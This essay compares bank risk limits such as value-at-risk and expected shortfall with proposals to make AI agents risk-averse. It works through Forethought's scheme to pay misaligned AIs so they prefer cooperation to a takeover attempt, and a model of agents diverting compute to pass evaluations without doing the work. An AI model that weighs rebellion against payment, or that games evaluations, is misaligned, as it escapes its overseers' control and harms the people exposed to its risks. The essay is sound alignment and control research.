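# Where the comparison between bank risk management and risk-averse AI agents breaks down

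## What is the comparison between banks and risk-averse AI agents?

Bank risk management is the practice of measuring how much a bank could lose and keeping that amount within a limit. Since the 1990s, banks have used statistics for much of the measuring. They have still suffered rare, very large losses, and much of the damage has fallen on creditors, taxpayers, and households and firms that had no dealings with the bank.

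An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running code or spending money, whereas a chatbot mostly supplies information for a person to act on. Some AI safety researchers want developers to train agents to be risk-averse, meaning roughly that the agents would prefer a modest, dependable gain to a small chance of an enormous one. Banks also looked cautious by the measures they used, but they left others to bear the harm from their rare disasters. The comparison raises the question of whether risk-averse agents would do the same.

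Tail risk is the chance of a rare and very large loss. It is externalized when the loss would fall mostly on people other than the one who chose to risk it. For example, a mine owner who skimps on a dam runs a tail risk, and most of that risk is externalized if the owner lives upstream of the dam and a village lies below it.

### How a bank measures and limits its risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank has only a set, small probability of exceeding. If a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 1% level, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so two desks can have the same VaR even if the average loss on those days is $12 million at one and $400 million at the other.

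*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) defines VaR in terms of wealth. Let W₀ be wealth at the start of a period, W₁ wealth at the end, and p the small probability. VaR is the number for which P(W₀ − W₁ ≤ VaR) = 1 − p. A bank can report this number, or management can set a ceiling on it. Traders who reach the ceiling must shrink or hedge their positions before they take on more. The ceiling requires P(W₁ ≥ F) ≥ 1 − p, where F is a floor under final wealth. If p = 0, the floor must hold in every case, and if p = 1, there is no limit. For any p in between, wealth may end below the floor with probability up to p, and the limit does not restrict how far below.

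Regulators also adopted VaR. From 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required banks and other large companies to report their exposure to market risk, and accepted VaR as one way of doing so. From January 1998 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, and the US Federal Reserve let large banks use VaR to work out how much capital they needed against market risk. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first.

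Expected shortfall, also known as CVaR, is the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%. It distinguishes the two trading desks because the average includes the size of the worst losses. Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting expected losses for a similar reason. They had proved that an investor under a VaR limit does best by leaving the very worst cases uninsured. VaR is still used despite this criticism. *Belief at Risk* (2026), which applies such measures to agents built on language models, describes both VaR and expected shortfall as still central in practice.

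### What "risk-averse" can mean for an AI agent

A risk-averse agent will give up some expected gain for a more certain outcome. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes such an agent as one that disfavours bets with widely varying outcomes and prefers a high chance of a decent result to a lower chance of a better one. The definition doesn't specify what the outcomes are measured in, which could be money, a training score or human lives. An agent can be risk-averse about one of these but not another.

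A developer can make an AI agent cautious in at least three ways, which behave differently at the extremes. One is to train the agent to maximize expected shortfall. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, this means the agent ranks its options by the average of the worst 1% of scores each could bring, and ignores how good the better scores are.

A developer can also leave the agent's goals unchanged and limit the risks it can take, as a bank does with its traders. The agent may then be risk-neutral, valuing a gamble at its average payoff, while the limit rules out some actions. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both at the US Federal Reserve, take this approach in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They start from the way banks calculate the expected loss on a loan: the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the outstanding amount the bank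 would then lose, times the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, they substitute the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how much the action can affect. They also prove that when harm is irreversible, only prevention can bring tail risk within a limit, because detection comes after the fact. This follows fairly directly from their assumption that review comes too late to stop the action, but it is a real difference from trading, where a bank can usually reduce a position.

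The remaining option is to shape the agent's preferences. Economists describe preferences over gambles with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and the agent picks the action with the highest average score. Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, is the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth. Each extra dollar adds less to the score than the one before, and the score levels off just below 1. A larger α makes the agent more cautious. The risk aversion is called "constant" because, unusually, the agent's attitude to a given gamble does not change with its wealth, so a CARA agent with a million dollars turns down the same bets as one with a single dollar.

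### The proposal to pay cautious agents

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, June 2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, makes the case for CARA agents. The paper begins with a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its usual example is an AI that wants paperclips. Such an AI may see rebellion against humans as its only way to get a great many paperclips, and it has little to lose by trying. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work, in money or computing power that it may spend more or less as it likes. But a risk-neutral AI would demand far too much. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe's resources, it will hold out for more than half of them.

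Risk aversion in resources lowers the payment needed to make an AI cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill use u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of the payments it expects. Suppose the AI thinks rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with $0 if it failed. Since u(0) = 0 and u is always below 1, the expected utility of rebelling is less than 0.5, however much the AI would gain. If the AI sees a 51% chance that humans will honour an offer of x dollars, the expected utility of cooperating is 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 when e^(−0.01x) is below 1/51, which means x must be above 100 × ln 51, or a little over $393. The AI would therefore prefer a 51% chance of receiving about $394 to a 50% chance of owning everything. Paid as a wage, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, $394 comes to around 10 cents a day.

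The same steps give a general price of (1/α) × ln(P/(P − Q)), where P is the AI's estimate of the chance of payment and Q is its estimate of the chance that a rebellion succeeds. If the AI is 90% sure of payment, the price falls to about $81, and even if it is only 50.1% sure, the price is about $622. Once Q reaches P, no offer is large enough. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be that confident, and hopes to strike deals with the less powerful AIs that come earlier. In the discussion of *Risk Averse AIs*, the version of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, Thornley said that an AI holding a salary worth $800 would attempt takeover only if it judged its chance of success to be above 99.97%. A footnote in that version distinguishes the proposal, which concerns real resources, from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which makes an AI cautious about its training score.

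Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) suits the purpose partly because an agent's reluctance to gamble doesn't change with its wealth, and because trainers can reward the right choices without knowing how wealthy the AI believes it is. More risk aversion is not always better. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of α = 0.01 would cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 rather than steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, but a much more risk-averse AI would steal. The theft would harm other people, but that harm is small and nearly certain, whereas a tail risk is large and unlikely. A larger doubt is whether caution learned in training will carry over to a gamble for the whole world, as the scheme requires, since developers can train an AI only on small gambles.

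Forethought makes one comparison with finance, and it favours risk-averse AI. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers design salaries and bonuses to make them closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money. Developers could do something similar to get bold work out of a cautious AI. A sceptic may reply that traders' caution about their own money doesn't limit what they risk with other people's. Similarly, the $394 calculation includes the $0 the AI ends up with if its rebellion fails, but not any harm the failed rebellion does to everyone else.

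### The argument from banking

The sceptic's worry can be put as an argument in five steps:

1. Banks kept a measure of their own risk under a limit.
2. Rare, large losses built up in the region that the measure left out.
3. When those losses arrived, other people paid much of the bill.
4. A risk-averse AI agent would also keep some measure of its own risk low.
5. So risk-averse AI agents may also build up rare, large losses that other people pay for.

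No published text appears to make the whole argument, but parts of it are in print. Nagaraj and Lee apply bank risk measures to AI agents, but in their work the caution belongs to the institutions that run the agents. Basak and Shapiro supply material for the first two steps. They note that some banks and hedge funds took large losses when the market fell in August 1998, at a time when VaR models seem to have been in wide use among them, and they offer their theory as a possible explanation. The match between their model and this episode is suggestive, but it does not establish that VaR limits caused the losses.

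The argument is weakest at the inference in step 5. Steps 1 to 3 describe what happened at banks but not why. The losses may have happened because a bank's shareholders can lose only what they put in, because governments sometimes rescue banks, or because banks react to one another's sales, so that a fall in prices can cause further falls. If one of these caused the losses and AI agents have no counterpart to it, step 5 does not follow. But if the measure alone was enough to cause them, the argument holds for any agent that uses the same measure.

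### One choice and three sources of externalized tail risk

A small example shows how these explanations differ. An agent must choose between a safe action, S, which yields 1 for certain, and another action, T, which yields 1.20 with probability 0.995 and loses 100 with probability 0.005. The expected value of T is 0.995 × 1.20 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.694.

A fully liable agent bears the whole loss itself. If it is risk-neutral, it picks S, because S has an expected payoff of 1 and T has one of 0.694. Suppose the agent instead ranks actions by their 1% quantile, which is the highest payoff that it will fall short of in at most 1% of cases. This is VaR expressed as a payoff. The loss of 100 has a probability of only 0.5%, so it does not affect the quantile. The agent picks T, because the 1% quantile is 1.20 for T and 1 for S.

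By contrast, an agent that ranks actions by expected shortfall picks S. Half of the worst 1% of T's cases are losses of 100 and the other half are gains of 1.20, so the average is −49.4. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 also picks S. If the units are dollars, it values T about as much as a guaranteed 33 cents.

The next case caps the agent's own loss at 5. The total damage when T goes wrong is still 100, but the agent pays 5 and other people pay 95. A risk-neutral agent now values T at 0.995 × 1.20 − 0.005 × 5 = 1.169 and switches to it. The CARA agent also switches, because at α = 0.01 it is close to risk-neutral over stakes of a few dollars. It would need an α of about 0.5, fifty times as large, to stay with S. The expected-shortfall agent stays with S because the average of T's worst 1% of outcomes is still negative, at −1.9.

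Finally, if the agent's reward leaves out the loss, T scores 1.20 whether or not the disaster happens. The agent then chooses between a certain 1.20 and a certain 1, so it picks T whatever its attitude to risk. Making the agent more cautious cannot help, because its reward no longer includes any risk.

| How the agent ranks actions | Agent bears the whole loss | Agent's loss capped at 5 | Reward omits the loss |
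|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | T worth 0.694: picks S | T worth 1.169: picks T | T worth 1.20: picks T |
| 1% quantile (VaR) | T worth 1.20: picks T | T worth 1.20: picks T | T worth 1.20: picks T |
| Average of the worst 1% (expected shortfall) | T worth −49.4: picks S | T worth −1.9: picks S | T worth 1.20: picks T |
| CARA, α = 0.01 (as a certain payoff) | T worth 0.33: picks S | T worth 1.17: picks T | T worth 1.20: picks T |

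An agent can therefore externalize tail risk because of its risk measure, because its own losses are capped, or because its reward omits the loss. The measure is at fault when the quantile agent accepts T with its own money at stake. Strictly, that loss is externalized only if it exceeds what the agent can pay, but an agent that risks 100 to gain an extra 0.20 may well be unable to pay. The cap is at fault when an agent weighs its own outcomes correctly but most of the damage falls on others. When the reward omits the harm entirely, the reward itself has to be improved.

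*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model in which part of the loss is missing in this way. Pinter is at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the model, firms give computing capacity to an AI agent, which splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. The agent maximizes m × Π + f(b), where Π is the firm's profit, b is the capacity the agent diverts to the unauthorised task, f(b) is the score it earns by doing so, and m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given that an economy-wide disaster may destroy part of output. The disaster becomes more likely as the agents together divert more capacity.

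When disaster becomes more likely, m falls and f(b) is unchanged. Useful work is then worth less to the agent relative to diversion, so the agent diverts more. Market prices counteract this, because useful computing becomes more valuable at the margin as agents withdraw it. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central answers implied fairly little diversion, but this is weak evidence about the size of the problem. The mechanism is the relevant part here, and it requires neither a VaR limit nor an agent with cautious preferences.

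Banks used VaR and also had a cap on their own losses, so we cannot separate the effects of the two using the history of banking. A risk-neutral agent under a VaR limit shows how they combine. Suppose the limit allows at most a 1% chance of losing more than 5. T meets this limit because its chance of a larger loss is 0.5%. An agent liable for the full loss would still choose S, because the limit permits T without making it more attractive. If the agent's own loss were capped at 5, it would prefer T, and the limit would allow that choice. A limit on expected shortfall would have ruled out T if it counted the full loss of 100 and did not allow an average loss of 49.4 in the worst 1% of cases.

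We can test each lesson from banking by removing the assumption peculiar to banks and checking whether the result still follows. Without the cap on its losses, the risk-neutral agent goes back to S. That result therefore depends on limited liability, the rule or circumstance that caps what a decision-maker can lose, and it applies only to AI agents whose own losses have some cap. The quantile agent picks T with or without the cap, and that result applies to any agent that ranks its options in the same way.

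## Does the blind spot come from banking or from the risk measure?

Basak and Shapiro proved that a limit on value-at-risk (VaR) can leave the worst losses in place, and even enlarge them, for an ordinary risk-averse investor with no depositors, shareholders or rescuers to absorb them. The blind spot therefore comes from the risk measure and would exist without banks. Because the investor in their model bears every loss, the proof can't explain why other people end up paying.

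### The investor who leaves the worst cases uninsured

The investor starts with wealth W₀ and chooses end-of-period wealth W₁ to maximize expected utility. Markets are complete, meaning that for each possible future, or "state", the investor can buy a claim that pays a dollar in that state and nothing in any other. By trading these claims, the investor can become richer in some states and poorer in others, as long as the whole plan costs no more than W₀. The VaR limit requires P(W₁ ≥ F) ≥ 1 − p, so the probability that wealth ends below the floor F can be at most p.

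Let ξ be the price of a dollar paid only in a given state, divided by the probability of that state. ξ is high in states where the economy does badly, because money is scarce there. If two states each have a 1% probability and ξ is 2.5 in one and 1.2 in the other, a dollar costs 2.5 cents in the first and 1.2 cents in the second.

The best plan divides the states into three regions:

- In the good states, where ξ is low, the investor ends above the floor without any insurance.
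- In the intermediate states, wealth would fall below the floor without insurance, so the investor buys just enough to end exactly on it.
- In the worst states, where ξ is highest, the investor buys no insurance and ends far below the floor. These states have a total probability of exactly p.

In symbols, W₁ = I(yξ) in the good and worst states, and W₁ = F in between. I is the inverse of marginal utility, so a higher price ξ means less wealth, and y is the number that makes the plan cost exactly W₀.

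The limit lets the investor leave any states with a total probability of p uninsured. Leaving out the states that are most expensive to insure saves the most money. The choice depends only on p and on prices, so timid and bold investors leave the same states uninsured. Insuring the intermediate states leaves less money for all the others, so the worst states turn out worse than they would with no limit.

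One of the paper's examples assumes an investor with logarithmic utility, a one-year horizon, a floor at 90% of initial wealth and p = 1%. If the investor starts with $100, the VaR limit cuts the chance of ending the year below $90 from about 28% to 1%. But in the worst 1% of cases, the investor ends with about $35 on average under the limit, compared with about $40 without it. (Both figures are low because an investor with these preferences would borrow heavily to buy stocks.) In all the cases Basak and Shapiro tabulated, losses in the worst states were between 1% and 10% larger with the limit than without it. So the limit makes the worst cases slightly worse, but its bigger failing is that it doesn't improve them.

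The limit can also encourage gambling before the period ends. If markets have fallen and the investor is near the boundary between the intermediate and the worst states, a good run of stock prices would bring wealth back up to the floor. The investor therefore holds more stock than one with no limit would. The investor is risking their own money, though an outsider might take this for a trader gambling with someone else's.

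### When an AI agent can do the same

The proof does not rely on limited liability, since the investor bears the full loss and never ends in debt. It involves no bailouts and no managers whose interests differ from those of shareholders. The result also does not depend on regulators' errors, because the investor knows every probability and obeys the limit exactly.

The proof needs a limit that restricts only the probability of a loss, an investor who optimizes against that limit, and markets that let the investor move wealth between states at known prices. It also assumes that prices don't jump suddenly. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allowed for jumps and found that the investor moved towards insuring every state, which eased the problem. But an investor who underestimated the jumps broke the VaR limit.

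An AI agent can move losses between states without a stock market. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and has $4,000 a week to spend on prevention. Without prevention, a leak would happen in 3% of weeks and a power cut in 2%. Each does $20,000 of damage and costs $1,000 a week to prevent. A fire would break out in 0.8% of weeks and do $500,000 of damage, and preventing it costs the full $4,000. No two of these happen in the same week.

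If the agent simply minimizes average damage, it spends its whole budget on fire prevention. Leaks and power cuts then do $1,000 of damage a week on average. Suppose its developer now requires that damage exceed $10,000 in at most 1% of weeks. The agent has to prevent leaks and power cuts, and the $2,000 left over is too little to prevent fires. Weeks with serious damage fall from 5% to 0.8%, but average damage rises from $1,000 to $4,000.

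The agent could do this because it had a budget to divide and knew roughly how likely each accident was. An agent that chooses once among a few fixed options can't shift losses around, though it may still pick an option with a terrible worst case if the limit allows it. An agent that can't tell rare disasters from common accidents can't selectively neglect the disasters. The theorem therefore applies best to agents that plan long tasks and control resources, and least to a model that gives a single answer.

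*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that VaR is not sub-additive, meaning the VaR of two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. This further weakness matters for agents with many tasks. If a 1% limit on the chance of disaster applies to each task separately, an agent can carry out 100 independent tasks that each have a 0.8% chance of disaster, stay within the limit every time, and still have a 55% chance of causing at least one disaster.

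### Limiting the size of losses

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting expected losses instead, with the condition E[ξ × max(F − W₁, 0)] ≤ ε. Here ε is the allowance for losses below the floor F, valued at the prices of the states in which they occur. A loss twice as deep uses twice as much of the allowance. Under this limit, the investor buys partial insurance against the worst states, ends up with more wealth in them than an investor with no limit, and never holds more stock than that investor. In the warehouse, a limit of $1,000 on average damage would lead the agent to prevent fires again.

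The paper compares the two limits across 81 combinations of risk aversion, horizon and strictness. In every combination, losses in the worst states were larger under VaR, ranging from 1% larger to 16 times as large. The gap was widest for the least risk-averse investors. For the most risk-averse investors with a three-month horizon, it never exceeded 8%. This suggests that the choice of limit matters most for an agent whose underlying preferences are not very risk-averse.

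The remedy resembles expected shortfall, but it counts losses below a fixed floor, whereas expected shortfall averages a fixed worst fraction of cases, whether or not they fall below a floor.

### How AI objectives treat a rare loss

The objectives a developer might give an AI agent differ in how the value they assign to a gamble changes as a rare loss grows. The table shows these values for a gamble that has a 99.5% chance of gaining 1 and otherwise loses 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

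| Objective | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% quantile (VaR) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | 0.5 | −4 | −49 |
| Average of the worst 1% (expected shortfall) | −49.5 | −499.5 | −4,999.5 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 (as a certain payoff) | 0.13 | −471 | −9,470 |

The quantile doesn't change when the losses beyond it grow, so an agent that maximizes it has the same blind spot as the investor under a VaR limit. Expected shortfall does change, because its average includes the largest losses. An agent with CARA utility hardly reacts to a loss of 100, but it considers a small chance of losing 10,000 nearly as bad as losing it for certain.

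CARA can therefore err in the opposite direction. Forethought imagines an AI that values blue paperclips, dislikes red ones just as much, and has α = 0.01. It would refuse a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips if the offer carried a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An agent that maximized expected shortfall at the 1% level would accept, because the bad outcome makes up a millionth of its worst 1% of cases and lowers their average by only 0.002 of a paperclip.

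A developer could also bring the blind spot back by putting a CARA agent under a VaR limit. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that the first dollar of wealth has infinite marginal utility, whereas under CARA its marginal utility is finite. But the same reasoning about costs applies, so the cheapest way to meet the limit would still be to protect every state except those that cost the most to protect.

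### Which measures do AI researchers use?

Pure VaR seems to be a minority choice in recent reinforcement learning. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) mentions in passing that work on safety typically limits the average cost, and that most work on tail risk uses expected shortfall. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) adds that manufacturing favours penalizing variance, because engineers already think in terms of process variation. It also mistakenly groups VaR with the "coherent" risk measures, which must be sub-additive, as VaR is not always.

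CARA appears in this literature under the name "entropic risk". *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives the utility function behind entropic risk as (1/β)(1 − e^(−βx)), which is CARA multiplied by a constant. According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, entropic risk is also the only one of these risk measures that works with standard algorithms, which solve a long task by working backwards one step at a time. The same paper notes that practitioners still often prefer VaR or expected shortfall.

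Researchers have applied expected shortfall to language models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a limit on average harm is not enough because very safe responses can offset harmful ones, so a model can meet the limit and still occasionally produce something severely harmful. They train a model on the average score of its worst responses to each prompt, and let the user choose what fraction counts as the worst. One model trained this way came close to matching models trained separately for each fraction. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

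Some methods still use quantiles, however. *RiskPO* (2025), a paper on training language models with rewards that a program can check, cites earlier methods that optimize a quantile directly. Tangri and Calliess themselves aim to enforce a VaR limit of the same form as the one in the 2001 theorem. The probability that total cost exceeds a limit ℓ must be at most ε.

The probability of a rare event is hard to estimate from a few samples, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition, (1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost, ℓ is the cost limit, and ε is the allowed probability of exceeding it. When ε is 2%, σ can be at most a seventh of the gap between μ and ℓ. A rare but enormous cost would raise σ and break this condition, even if its probability were well under 2% and the original constraint would allow it.

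In three simulated tasks, the method brought the average chance of exceeding the limit down to between 0.2% and 1.6%, but a simulated walking robot earned a reward of only 81, compared with 1,321 under a standard method with no limit. The main results report how often costs exceeded the limit but not by how much, so the evaluation still has the blind spot. Underestimating the tail is evidently not limited to banks, since Tangri and Calliess also found that a normal distribution fitted to the robot's costs would have understated the chance of exceeding the limit by a factor of about two million.

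### Whose loss counts?

Expected shortfall and CARA respond to the size of a loss only if that loss is part of the quantity they are applied to. In the theorem, that quantity is the investor's own wealth. For the language models that Liu and Wu's group trained, it is a score from another model that predicts human preferences, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Harm to other people counts only as far as it changes the investor's wealth or the language model's penalized score.

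A risk-averse agent avoids outcomes that are bad by its own values, which may not be the outcomes that people fear. Forethought gives the example of an AI that values only human welfare and is as risk-averse about welfare as it is about resources. Such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of an even worse future. Its risk aversion would be working as designed, and more of it would only strengthen the motive, because the fault lies in what the AI counts as a catastrophe.

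Forethought argues that a CARA agent often wouldn't seize power to prevent what it considers a catastrophe, because it values softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing it. In the paperclip example, the AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and, if it cooperates, a 51% chance of receiving payment worth 394 blue paperclips. Suppose there is also an independent 20% risk of 2,000 red paperclips, which only a successful rebellion would remove. Rebelling then leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but that includes a 10.2% chance that the catastrophe happens and the AI has its 394 blue paperclips as compensation.

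At α = 0.01, those 394 paperclips reduce the weight of a catastrophe to e^(−3.94), or about 1.94%, of its usual value. Cooperation is therefore about as bad as an unmitigated risk of 9.8% + 0.0194 × 10.2%, or about 9.998%. This is just below the 10% risk from rebellion, so the AI cooperates. The margin is thin because 394 is barely above the minimum offer of 393, which is also the minimum when no catastrophe is possible.

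In a later comment, Thornley considers a harder case, in which honest advice leads to catastrophe with 99% probability and rebelling leads to an unmitigated catastrophe with 50% probability. The AI still gives honest advice if it has at least a 49.5% chance of first "banking" some value, which means securing something the catastrophe won't cancel. Thornley thinks almost all goals allow this. Even an AI that cares only about paperclips in the year 3000 could launch some paperclips into space.

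The weak point is that some catastrophes would destroy whatever the AI had banked. Forethought mentions an AI that values safety research and fears that all of it will be lost. That loss would presumably include any research the AI had paid for. Forethought also acknowledges a limit on obedience. An AI that is 90% sure of receiving and spending its payment in the worlds where catastrophe strikes will follow instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by about ten. If the risk starts out very low, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would need to be more than 99.9% sure to follow it. Forethought advises against combining CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare unless respect for rules, laws and human instructions constrains that goal.

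Economists have found a similar gap between a bank's own risk and the harm it could do to others. In *CoVaR* (2016), Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier measure a bank's contribution to systemic risk by ΔCoVaR, which is the VaR of the whole financial system when that bank is in distress minus the system's VaR when the bank is in its median state. Across institutions, they found that ΔCoVaR was only loosely related to a bank's own VaR, so limiting a bank's VaR does little to control its contribution to systemic risk.

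In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Acharya and colleagues (2017) reverse the condition. Their systemic expected shortfall is how much capital a bank is expected to lack when the banking system as a whole has too little. They reason that a bank's failure does far more damage when no healthy rival can take over its business. Both measures rely on losses that occur together, but such losses don't prove that the bank caused the system's losses, since a recession can hurt the bank and the system at the same time.

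The same distinction applies to AI agents. Suppose that agents A and B each gain 1 unit in 99.5% of weeks and lose 5 units in the rest. When A loses, nobody else does, but when B loses, other people lose 95 units. VaR, expected shortfall and CARA utility, calculated from each agent's own outcomes, are identical for A and B at any level of caution. Other people's average loss over the worst 1% of weeks is zero for A and 47.5 units for B. For a bank, economists have to infer this average loss to others from market prices and a handful of crises. An AI developer can sometimes measure it more directly by running a simulated task with and without the agent and comparing what happens to everyone else, though this works only for harms that the simulation includes.

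## Do AI agents have anything like limited liability?

Some AI agents have something like limited liability. If the worst thing that can happen to an agent is shutdown, its own losses are limited, while the harm it does to other people may not be. A bank's shareholders are in a similar position, since they lose their shares if the bank fails but keep their other assets. But the law limits shareholders' losses, whereas the limit on an agent's losses depends on what the agent values, which training may be able to change.

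### Why a capped loss makes a gamble attractive

Banks fund their loans and investments mostly with borrowed money, including deposits. Suppose a bank owes D and its assets turn out to be worth X. If X is more than D, the shareholders pay off the debt and keep the rest. If X is less than D, they get nothing but don't owe the shortfall. Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020), in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, write the creditors' payoff as min(X, D) and the shareholders' payoff as max(X − D, 0). The shareholders' payoff is that of a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price without any obligation to do so.

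An option becomes more valuable when the outcome is more uncertain. Suppose the bank owes $95. A safe loan would leave it with assets of $100 for certain, so the shareholders would get $5. A riskier loan would leave it with either $120 or $70, each with a 50% chance. Its assets would then average $95, which is $5 less than with the safe loan, but the shareholders would get either $25 or nothing, which averages $12.50. They would be $7.50 better off on average at the expense of the creditors, whose average payoff would fall from $95 to $82.50.

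This incentive weakens as the shareholders put in more of their own money. If the bank owed only $50, the shareholders would bear the whole $30 drop in the bad case. The riskier loan would give them $45 on average, compared with $50 from the safe one, so they would turn it down unless they preferred risk.

### Limits on a trader who barely minds how large a loss is

Once the bank is bankrupt, its shareholders don't care how much more it loses. S-shaped utility describes such preferences more broadly, combining caution about gains with near-indifference between a large loss and a huge one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed this pattern in people's choices. A simple version scores a gain of x as √x and a loss of x as −√x, so a loss of $10,000 counts only ten times as much as a loss of $100.

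Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, point out that these preferences can be rational, because a trader who brings down a bank loses only a job and perhaps a reputation, however much the bank loses. They prove that a limit on expected shortfall does not lower the utility such a trader can reach. A limit on VaR, which is looser at the same level, does not lower it either.

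In the proof, the trader aims for a payoff that is either a modest gain, nearly all the time, or an enormous loss, with a tiny probability. The trader funds the gain by selling insurance against the disaster. As the disaster becomes rarer, the loss can grow in proportion, so the average of the worst 1% of cases stays the same. The trader's dislike of the loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, so the loss has less and less effect on expected utility.

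The table shows two such payoffs for a trader who starts with no money and whose expected shortfall at the 1% level may not exceed $10. It uses the Black-Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, with a one-year horizon, a zero interest rate, and a stock with an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 25%.

| | Aiming for a $1 gain | Aiming for a $10 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 billion |
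| Loss in a disaster | about $1,100 | about $16 billion |
| Average of the worst 1% of cases | −$10 | −$10 |
| Trader's expected utility | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Average squared loss | about 120 | about 3 billion |

The trader prefers the second payoff, and the limit allows it.

Both payoffs require complete markets, as in Basak and Shapiro's model, and no upper limit on the price of a dollar in the worst states relative to their probability. To gain $1, the trader has to sell insurance for about nine times its expected cost, and to gain $10, for about fifty times. In the Black-Scholes model, there is always a disaster rare enough for insurance against it to sell at such a price. In practice, few people would buy a $16 billion promise from a trader who couldn't keep it. Armstrong and Brigo accept that complete markets are an idealization, and expect the infinitely bad results in their theorem to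 be only very bad in practice. They argue that risk managers who rely on expected shortfall should explain which features of real markets make it work.

The paper also proposes a limit that does work, based on a concave utility function, which penalizes losses more than in proportion to their size. A loss of x scores −x^γ, with γ greater than 1, and the average score must stay above some level. With γ = 2, this limits the average squared loss, which rises from about 120 to about 3 billion between the two payoffs in the table, so a trader would have to stop long before the second one. The proof again assumes complete markets. It also assumes that the price of insuring disasters doesn't rise too fast as they become rarer, and that no finite budget could fully satisfy the trader. In the Black-Scholes model, the price condition holds, and the budget condition holds for a trader whose utility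 has no upper bound.

Expected shortfall fails here because it counts losses only in proportion to their size. The limit Basak and Shapiro recommended is also proportional, but it would do better because it values each loss at the market price of insuring against it, which caps the premiums the trader can collect.

### What changes when the limit applies all the time

The theorem assumes that the risk manager checks only the payoff at the end of the period, but trading desks usually report their exposure at least daily. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) therefore studies a limit that applies at every moment. The trader has S-shaped utility and can hold only cash and a stock, again in a Black-Scholes market. The risk manager repeatedly calculates how much the current position could lose over a short window if the trader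 left it unchanged.

Under these conditions, limits on VaR and expected shortfall become effective again. To imitate the two-valued payoff by buying and selling stock, a trader must take huge positions when the price is near the trigger and time is running out. The limits prevent this by capping the position at every moment, but they don't remove the wish to gamble. In the paper's numerical examples, a trader whose portfolio is worth less than zero takes the largest position the limit allows.

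The result holds only if the stock's Sharpe ratio (its expected return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility) is below a threshold. If the interest rate is zero, the threshold for a 1% VaR limit is 2.33/√Δ, where Δ is the length of the window in years. For a window of 30 trading days, the threshold is about 6.7. Ordinary stocks are far below this, and the stock used for the table has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6.

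The threshold doesn't depend on how much loss the limit permits, but that amount still matters to the bank. In one example with an expected-shortfall limit, a risk-averse manager would prefer the trader to hold only cash if the permitted loss exceeded about 130% of starting capital.

The limits fail again if the trader can buy derivatives, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the stock price. The trader can buy the two-valued payoff as a single contract that satisfies the limit today. If the market moves and the contract comes close to breaching the limit, the trader swaps it for another that satisfies the limit comfortably. Armstrong and colleagues instead suggest continuous limits based on a concave utility function.

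For an AI agent, whether risk builds up gradually or all at once may matter more than the Sharpe ratio. Frequent checks can stop an agent that builds up a dangerous position through many small purchases. They are less useful if the agent can create the whole risk in one step, for example by signing a contract or releasing software with a rare but disastrous fault.

Chen and colleagues reach a milder conclusion by assuming that the bank's wealth can't fall below zero. They also assume that shareholders are risk-averse about what remains after the debt and that markets are complete. With no risk limit, the bank loses everything in the worst states in order to have more in the good ones. A sufficiently strict limit on either VaR or expected shortfall reduces the probability of default, but when the bank does default, it still ends with nothing, so its creditors get nothing. Both limits lead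 the bank to make the same investments, so expected shortfall loses the advantage over VaR that it had for an investor who bears every loss.

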